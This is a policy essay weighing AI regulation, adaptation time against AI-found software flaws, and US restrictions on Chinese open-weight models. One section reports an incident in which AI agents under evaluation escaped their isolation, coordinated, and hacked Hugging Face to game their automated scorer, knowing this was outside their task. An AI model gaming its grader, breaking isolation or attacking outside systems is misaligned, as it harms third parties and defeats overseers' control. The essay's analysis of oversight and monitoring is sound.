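The critics' case is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure. Yet most American rules now in force require disclosure, which burdens developers less. The main exception has been an export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it would have barred a company from releasing a model that its own tests found to pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. An industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year. Governor Hochul's amendments then brought the Act into line with California's law, which doesn't bar such releases.

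### Revenue, users and influence

Critics have good reason to expect lost revenue to matter more when followers are close. A leader has to earn back its training costs before a cheaper equivalent arrives. If it has less time to do so, a rule that delays sales uses up a larger share of that time. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

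But followers reduce the leaders' revenue whether or not there is a rule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development, though Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) challenges this. Even if Ball is right, the critics still have to show how much a rule adds to that loss, and they can't do so by pointing to Kimi K3. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the scientist Gary Marcus replied that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much AI regulation. The timing supports him, since the main frontier law in force when K3 appeared was SB 53, which requires little more than disclosure.

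Some people who want more regulation support the claim about users. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration in August 2026 that without consistent policy, customers would have an incentive to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. The senators were objecting to unpredictability and asking for clear rules. Bresnick thinks price and the freedom to adapt a model matter more, though he agrees that erratic policy makes things worse. The safety concern is that these users leave monitored services for downloaded weights.

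Critics of regulation argue that America should not burden its leading developers, because the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Many supporters of regulation share that premise. Anthropic, for example, writes that democracies must lead in AI for this reason, but it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. The EU is a difficult case for the critics because the leading developers are American or Chinese, yet the EU has written the frontier law with the strongest powers over foreign companies. Its influence comes from the size of its market. A country that stays ahead in AI but writes no rules may have little to offer when others choose which rules to copy.

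### Do followers copy restraint?

Defenders of first-instance rules can reply that followers copy the leaders' practices as well as their models. If American companies test their models and delay dangerous releases, Chinese companies may do the same. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) thinks national rules on greenhouse gases have probably encouraged international action, though he admits the claim needs more support than he gives it.

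In AI, there is little evidence that followers copy leaders' restraint. The best example is Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which resembles a leader's staged release. But Z.ai then published the weights, which Anthropic has not done with Mythos Preview. In its larger choice to publish its flagship models at all, Z.ai followed DeepSeek's example. Followers seem more willing to copy a two-week delay than to withhold weights entirely, which would take away their way of reaching customers abroad.

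The Chinese government may matter more than the American example. In a July 2026 speech at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also warned of AI's rapid advance. The Wire China (2026) suggests that limits on open-weight models may now be necessary. If Beijing imposes them, it will be hard to tell whether American restraint influenced the decision.

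### Harms that a follower's release does not change

Sunstein mainly objects that the argument treats all regulation as having one purpose. The Clean Air Act reduces harm in America whatever China does, so nobody says that America should have no such law until China passes one. Liability for fraud and rules that protect property work in the same way. He argues that even with greenhouse gases, a country that cuts its emissions alone gains something.

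The comparison with greenhouse gases is weaker for the misuse of a copied capability, because every attacker in the world can use a single published model, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide a country doesn't emit reduces the total. The critics are right that acting alone achieves little against this misuse once the follower has published.

The comparison with air pollution works well for dangers inside a leading company, such as an unreleased model that its developer fails to control. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. A Chinese release does not make this duty pointless. A careless follower could have a similar accident, but the danger is greater if the leader is careless too. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, says the law has to counter a company's "extremely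 strong incentive to take a shortcut" on safety. A competitor a few months behind strengthens that incentive.

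## The case that delay is worth having

Supporters of first-instance rules can accept much of what critics say about followers. In their view, the rules were meant to ensure that someone learns of a dangerous capability early and that defenders start work before attackers have it, not to stop the capability from spreading. The idea predates the recent Chinese models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, concluded that overseeing the largest developers would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Supporters add that some harms start inside a leading company, before any follower has the capability.

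### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She means a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She offers this preparation as an alternative to trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely.

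Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. If the target is the most advanced systems at any given time, regulators can watch a handful of enormous training runs. But a policy against misuse has to control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that permanent control would be invasive and ineffective, though she favours keeping new models private for a while.

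The buffer begins when people can clearly see a capability coming and ends when the capability becomes widely available. It may therefore be longer than the lead time, which starts only when the capability appears. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, and better forecasting can lengthen it by helping people see the capability coming sooner. Toner thought the buffer for biological weapons had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats.

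Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what people could do with the time. Their senior author, Markus Anderljung, was also the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given, much as a country might build flood defences whatever happens to emissions. For an attack on a power grid, it could take three forms:

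- avoidance, which makes an attack less likely, for example through international agreements to prosecute the attackers;
- defence, which makes an attempted attack fail, for example by finding and fixing flaws in the grid's software;
- remedy, which limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Remedies help whichever flaw the attackers used, including one that nobody had found. A generator, for example, keeps a hospital running when an attack cuts the power.

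Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring the results. They call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. They admit that adaptation can be very slow, as when governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Among other measures, they recommend that AI companies release frontier systems in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

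### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain why leaders reach dangerous capabilities first and why others follow. They model performance as a function of spending, p = f(i), where i is what a developer spends on computation for training and p is how well the resulting model performs. Better chips and algorithms improve f over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer can train a better model each year on the same budget.

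Suppose a capability appears once a model's performance passes some level. The developer that spends the most reaches that level first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By then, the biggest spender has a better model. This is a reason to test the leading developers' models in particular. It also means that defenders who can use the leaders' newest models may find flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

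The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast this happens. The computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the same performance about 22 months after the leader. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the lag for some hacking tasks is only about four months, so falling costs probably don't fully explain it. Pilz and colleagues leave published weights and industrial espionage out of their basic calculation and discuss them separately as faster ways for a capability to spread.

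The leaders' advantage doesn't always help defenders. Followers can catch up if models reach a point where better performance adds little in practice. In some fields, attack may also be easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

### What a few months are worth

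A small calculation shows how much a delay might achieve. Suppose that existing software has 1,000 flaws that a new AI model could find, and that defenders halve the number of unfixed flaws every h months. If attackers get the capability after a lead time of L months, the share of flaws still unfixed is

2^(−L/h).

The table gives the number remaining out of 1,000.

| Time defenders take to halve the number (h) | Lead time of 2 months | 5 months | 7 months |
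|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 250 | 31 | 8 |
| 2 months | 500 | 177 | 88 |
| 6 months | 794 | 561 | 445 |
| 12 months | 891 | 749 | 667 |

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so doubling the defenders' speed reduces the remaining flaws as much as doubling the delay. When defenders are slow, a slightly longer delay achieves little. With h at six months, two extra months reduce the remaining flaws from 561 to 445. Defenders who halved the number every two months would have reduced it to 177 without the extra time. The slow defenders would need a lead time of 15 months to match that.

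The benefit of holding a model back depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the leader sells access to everyone on the first day, attackers can try to use the capability immediately, and only the leader's safeguards can stop them. In that case, holding the model back could give defenders all the time before foreign developers catch up. The gain is smaller if the safeguards work well.

Estimates of h vary widely. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* puts the average at 159 days, or a little over five months, based on older data from more than 500 organisations. At that rate, about 515 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after five months. But Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, the 2019 study behind that figure, found that some firms fix half their flaws in a month while others take nearly a year. A five-month delay would therefore be nearly long enough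 for the fastest firms but would do very little for the slowest.

Organisations fix a software flaw faster when they know attackers are using it. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed flaws that the US government lists as already exploited. In 2025, 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw. This suggests telling organisations which flaws matter can do more than a general appeal to update software.

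### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is new flaws. If programmers add new flaws at a rate of *a* per month, the number unfixed moves towards *a* × *h* / ln 2 instead of zero. With 100 new flaws a month and *h* at six months, that limit is about 866, and 941 flaws would remain after five months instead of 561. Something similar happened in Abbasi's data, where the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. The share still open after 28 days fell from about 45 to 35 per cent, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells software for this work, so it has an interest in showing that current methods can't keep up.

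A heavier load can also slow defenders down. After a wave of serious flaws became public in October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cited reports that the people who respond to attacks were under strain (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He took this as a sign that the system was working, but the strain makes a constant h less plausible.

The calculation also assumes that defenders eventually fix everything. In a sample of 12 firms, Cyentia Institute found that half the flaws were gone within 90 days but 18 per cent were still open after a year. At a constant rate, about 6 per cent would have remained. Some owners never install the fix, so a longer delay does not help them.

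Fixes can help attackers too, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet sent to users. Defenders may spend a five-month delay publishing fixes, but when a capable open-weight model arrives, attackers can use those fixes to attack any computer whose owner hasn't installed them. The flaws these fixes reveal are much easier to find than the rest of the 1,000.

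Some defences give no protection until they are finished. Toner's suggestions for biology include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine, which take years to develop. If a vaccine takes three years, a lead time of seven months is hardly better than five months. Work on her other suggestions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, could start sooner. A short delay is therefore worth much more against hacking than against a new pathogen, unless governments begin preparing well before the capability appears.

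### Hazards inside the leading companies

A leading company can cause harm with a model it has never released. In July 2026, AI agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, the same test Z.ai later used on GLM-5.3.

The evaluation organisation METR investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer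 worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so some details may be wrong. They are fairly clear that about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and that the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without some of its usual safeguards.

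A rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed most of this. Lawfare makes the same criticism of government review before release, saying it fails to address risks from models that companies use internally. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) had warned the year before, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, that agents doing a company's research might sabotage its safety work or use its computers for unauthorised projects. The group, which included researchers from American and Chinese institutions, recommended that developers be able to detect serious misuse of computing power by their own agents, and that they secure their models against theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

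Theft also threatens the delay. If someone steals a leader's weights and passes them on, attackers may get the capability at once, and defenders lose the months they were counting on. A duty to protect the weights therefore helps even a government that is mainly worried about what followers will publish.

These hazards are the strongest part of the case for regulating leaders, because they don't depend on what followers publish. But rules have to require the right things. SB 53's duty to assess the risks of internal use was already in force when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Monitoring that detects and stops misbehaving agents would have been more useful than another written assessment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon have comparable capabilities. If they do, followers will need such monitoring too.

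### Someone has to learn of the danger and act

The Hugging Face intrusion also shows how easily people can fail to act on a warning. By OpenAI's account, in late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff handling it didn't know what that team had seen. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the agents were attacking Hugging Face within days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

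Lead time is just as easy to waste. If defenders learn of a capability two months late, a five-month lead leaves them three months to work. With h at two months, 354 of the 1,000 flaws would remain instead of 177. Delay without disclosure can be worse, because a company that keeps a dangerous model secret may give outside defenders no warning.

Laws that tie disclosure to release can leave defenders with no head start. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can publish a new model and its transparency report on the same day. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about their advanced models, either publicly or with selected agencies. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models in internal use. When they wrote, the American and British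 testing institutes assessed models only before external release. Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new legal powers to respond quickly to the information they receive.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a security flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. If attackers can find a flaw from so little information, a detailed public notice could help them more than it helps defenders. This is a reason to give defenders private access to a leading model before its general release, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing and OpenAI does through Daybreak.

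Early access mostly helps people find and write fixes faster. It does less for a small hospital outside the programme, which must still install them. To shorten h for the hospital, someone has to pay for staff or automate the updates, and a rule on AI developers does neither. The case for delay therefore depends on spending and effort by people whom first-instance rules don't cover.

### If the lag keeps shrinking

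The main objection is that the delay is becoming too short to matter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the measured lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. If this continues, a leading developer could lose sales and keep a useful model from honest customers for only a few weeks of delay.

In the calculation, the first months of a delay are the most valuable. With h at two months, the first month removes 293 flaws and the seventh only 37, so even a short delay can be worth having. But as the lag shrinks, each month lost leaves defenders with more additional unfixed flaws than the last. Cutting the lag from seven months to five leaves 89 more flaws unfixed, while cutting it from five to two leaves 323 more.

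Defenders of delay can reply that AI will make fixing faster too, and that if h falls as quickly as L, delay will remain as useful as before. The evidence so far is mixed. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, so even a two-month lead would cover several rounds of fixes for most of their users. But organisations as a whole have been getting slower at patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in a year. Those figures mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted hacking, so they don't show how organisations will respond to it.

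Governments can also stockpile equipment and train power company staff before the leading developer finishes its model, and they can use results from a developer's earlier models to judge what to expect. Starting early is a better response to a shrinking lag than holding models back for longer, because leaders can't control when followers publish. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years, but she thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely. That is a sound reason to invest in defences, but to justify a particular delay, a government would also have to show that defenders will use the time it gives them.

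## The case for restricting foreign models at home

No American regulator can make Z.ai or Moonshot delay a release. But a government can tell people and companies on its own territory which models they may use, sell or host. Supporters of this approach argue that a country which binds its own labs should also limit the foreign models its rules do not bind. They have three aims:

- equal terms, so that domestic developers don't lose customers to competitors with lighter duties;
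- protection for users against hidden behaviour in a model and against the transfer of their data abroad;
- less misuse, by making dangerous models harder for attackers to get.

A measure can serve one of these aims without serving the others. Removing a Chinese chatbot from app stores, for example, protects people's data but doesn't stop attackers from downloading the model's weights.

### One model, three ways to use it

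A business in Chicago can use a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own app or API, rent access from an American company that hosts the weights, or run a copy on its own hardware. DeepSeek's service sends the customer's prompts to servers in China, while an American host receives them itself. Two committees of the US House of Representatives accept that using an American host makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But the weights are the same wherever they run, so any hidden behaviour in them remains.

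Airbnb answers guests and hosts using customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which it runs on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, so a rule against paying Chinese developers would not affect it.

The table shows which uses each of the main measures would restrict, leaving aside how well a government could enforce it.

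| Measure | Chinese company's own service | Weights on an American host | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices and in procurement | In government only | In government only | In government only |
| Origin label | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only, if part of a product |
| Removal from app stores | App only | No | No |
| Limits on hosting | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on weight repositories | No | New downloads | New downloads |
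| Entity List | Some dealings with the developer | Some dealings with the developer | No |
| General ban | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |

### Government devices and purchases

Most governments that have restricted foreign models started with their own devices. Texas, New York and Virginia had all banned DeepSeek from state devices by mid-February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it the same month. Parts of the US Commerce Department soon did the same, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Congress then wrote a ban for intelligence systems into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, with exceptions for national security and research.

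The broadest American measure in force is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in July 2026 but did not publish until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department's reasons are that Chinese law lets the state's intelligence services into private companies' systems and that the models may contain malware. An agency can ask for an exception if removal would harm its most important work.

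The order does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also names only DeepSeek, so it would not stop an agency from switching to Kimi or Qwen.

Compliance is difficult even inside government. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that it is hard to trace DeepSeek's models in other companies' products. Agencies also have to decide when a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs stops being a DeepSeek product. DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's outputs, and American developers can train their own models on the same outputs.

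### Labels and disclosure

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported that officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing (ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and no such rule is in force. Congress has also been working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

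A labeling rule would cover Airbnb, which most other measures miss. The label would help customers who care where a model came from. It would give them no information about how the model behaves, because a carefully tested copy of Qwen and an untested one would be labeled the same way.

### App removal in Italy, Berlin and South Korea

European regulators have used data protection law against DeepSeek's own service. The app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025, a day before Italy's data protection authority issued its order against the company. In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and in June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.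 The two companies then had to review her notice promptly and decide for themselves whether to remove the apps.

A year after denying that European law applied to it, DeepSeek cooperated more with a different Italian regulator. The competition authority had opened a case over the chatbot's weak warnings that its answers could be false, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

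South Korea got a quicker result. Its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, and the company changed its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in April. A company that wants users in a country has a reason to meet the regulator's terms. None of these actions covered the model's weights, and data protection didn't require them to, because a German company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers sends no data to China.

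### Hosts and repositories

Limits on hosting would affect many more businesses. In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). President Trump has not issued the order.

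No known test can show that a model has no hidden behaviour, so a cautious company might stop hosting Chinese models altogether if it had to guarantee this. A duty to monitor use, keep records and ban abusive accounts would be easier to meet. It would also restore some of the safeguards that a model loses when its developer publishes the weights.

Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. A host that downloads free weights may have no business with the developer, so the ban might not cover it. But some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Under those licences, the ban would apply to the largest hosts but not to smaller ones.

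Hugging Face, the biggest of the repositories where people download model weights, is an American company, so the government could order it to remove a model if it had the legal power. But Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, and people can also share weights directly. No American rule now limits what repositories carry. The administration's framework for reviewing new models, adopted in August 2026, states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

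### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods, software and technology. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says listing them would have effectively cut off American access to their models.

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025, but Americans can still download the company's models. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and downloading a published file doesn't send the company anything. A listing can still discourage closer dealings, such as joint engineering work in which an American hosting company shares technology with the developer.

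The Treasury's financial sanctions are much stronger because they can forbid almost all dealings with a company. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of imposing them on Chinese companies that had copied American models.

### The ban that Washington considered

Four days after Kimi K3's release, Axios reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. For several weeks, the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and the ban on cloud companies' dealings. They backed off after an outcry from the technology industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

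It is unclear how close the Trump administration came to a full ban. Politico's sources said officials never seriously discussed one, according to ifeng's *白宫被警告：若封禁中国模型，硅谷百家企业瞬间完蛋* (2026), a Chinese account of the Politico story. The accounts may differ because people use "ban" loosely. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes a combination of sanctions on Moonshot and a rule for cloud companies, which could keep most American businesses from using Kimi without forbidding anyone to download it.

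Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that by late July the White House was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work. This position allows it to punish particular companies without restricting the publication of weights. Some members of Congress have wanted to go further. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, but Congress has not passed it. As of December 2026 the United States has no general ban.

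### What the House committees recommended

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. The committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think the models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

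They made 12 recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit copying, and set durable rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals:

- a national initiative to develop American open-weight models;
- a standard for where companies get their models;
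- an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models.

Only one of these proposals, the bar on contract work and infrastructure, would forbid anyone to use a Chinese model. Airbnb could keep using Qwen unless the sourcing standard became compulsory and excluded it. The proposals have no legal force until Congress or an agency adopts them.

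The committees' own evidence gives mixed support to the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so a sudden ban would be disruptive. But six months of engineering is far less work than replacing the radio equipment on a country's phone masts. The comparison is stronger on tracing. An inspector can find a Huawei antenna by looking, but a company may not even know that it uses a renamed model. A bill of materials would be a sensible first step, and any stricter rule would need one.

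### Legal limits in the United States

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is probably the most serious obstacle to a ban on downloading weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held communist political mail from abroad unless the recipient asked for it. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify because nobody can read their billions of numbers as an argument or an instruction, but researchers do study and share them.

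Congress has more legal room to restrict a foreign company's own service than to ban model weights that run on American computers. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The justices relied on the risk that China could collect data about 170 million American users. The same reasoning would support a law against DeepSeek's app, but it would give little support to a ban on weights run in the United States, since none of the user's data goes to China.

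Sanctions face a separate obstacle because the president usually imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let him block the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The exemption lists publications, films, compact discs and works of art. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Moonshot could argue that its model weights are informational material because they are a freely published file of numbers. The government could reply that weights work more like a machine than a book. The courts have not settled the question. Congress could avoid it by passing a new statute, but that statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

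The Commerce Department has a power that fits better. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information and communications technology developed or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, if the technology poses an unacceptable risk. Under the rules, using a product counts as a transaction. The department drafted measures against Chinese open models as early as summer 2025, and this power would be the natural basis for them. However, the power rests on the same emergency act, so the exemption could still apply.

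The department's first ban under this power, in 2024, was on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It stopped sales and updates but did not penalise people who kept using the program. The same kind of order would have less effect on a downloaded model, because the model would keep working just as well without updates, while antivirus software soon becomes useless without them.

Labeling requirements are the legally safest option. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that required meat sellers to state the country of origin, and a rule requiring a similar factual statement about a model would have a good chance of being upheld.

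### Copies and derivatives

A ban that survived in court would still have to deal with the copies that people already have. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* argues that downloadable weights could make one nearly impossible to enforce. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte for each, a copy takes up

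2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running the model is more demanding, because all its parameters have to be in fast memory. Data-centre chips commonly have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would need at least ten of them. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, that is about $30 an hour, which would deter a casual user but not a criminal gang. The gang could rent the chips under a false name or in another country, and a company that rents out bare hardware usually can't see which model a customer runs.

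Derivative models make enforcement even harder. An inspector with access to a model's weights can compare them with the original's, since light retraining changes most of them only slightly. Someone using a product from outside can only observe its behaviour. And if a company trains a new model from scratch on a Chinese model's outputs, comparing weights won't reveal the connection.

### How well restrictions serve each aim

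The case for equal terms depends on what domestic companies have to do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model for risks involving hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. A regulator could download Kimi K3 and test it without Moonshot's help. If the model failed, American companies would have to stop hosting it and using it in their products.

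Applying the same test to all models would be fairer than a ban based on nationality. But if the test accounts for how easily users can bypass an open-weight model's refusals, American open-weight models with the same abilities would fail too. If it doesn't, it would leave out the main difference between open and closed models. Banning only Chinese models would currently treat them much more strictly than American ones, because American frontier laws mostly require disclosure.

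Restrictions work best at preventing data transfer to foreign developers. The risk comes from the developer's own service, which regulators can remove from app stores and agencies can block. Running the model on an American host removes most of that risk, so preventing data transfer is not a reason to ban the weights.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason to worry about the weights themselves. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment with the downloaded version of DeepSeek's R1. In response to ordinary requests, 19 per cent of R1's code had security flaws, rising to 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but the code is unsafe either way. Customers would get the same flawed code from an American company hosting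 the model. The finding supports testing models systematically and keeping untested ones away from power grids, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a company from using Qwen to summarise customer complaints.

Restrictions are least effective against misuse. A hosting ban can bind companies that obey the law, but it does not stop a criminal from running a local copy. The House committees cite attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year earlier, but that block was meant to protect official data and did not limit what an attacker could run.

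A hosting ban would inconvenience the less capable attackers who depend on a rented service. Some would give up, but others would move from an American host, which can watch for abuse and comply with court orders, to a foreign one that may do neither. Requiring American hosts to monitor use therefore looks more useful against misuse than banning hosting.

Waiting for obvious harm before restricting open models would not solve the problem either. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments would panic and ban open models if criminals used them to do billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet collapsed. Such a ban could discourage new releases, but the attackers would keep the models they had used.

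### Objections and replies

Start-ups object mainly to the cost. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, sent the White House a letter from 179 founders and companies. They argued that a ban on downloading foreign models would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading elsewhere, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. One founder, Suhail Doshi, said that hundreds of companies would be finished instantly, and that this would benefit Anthropic because they would all have to pay it. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Review, gives the example of Lindy.ai, which was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees, and cut the cost of running its AI by 90% when it switched to DeepSeek.

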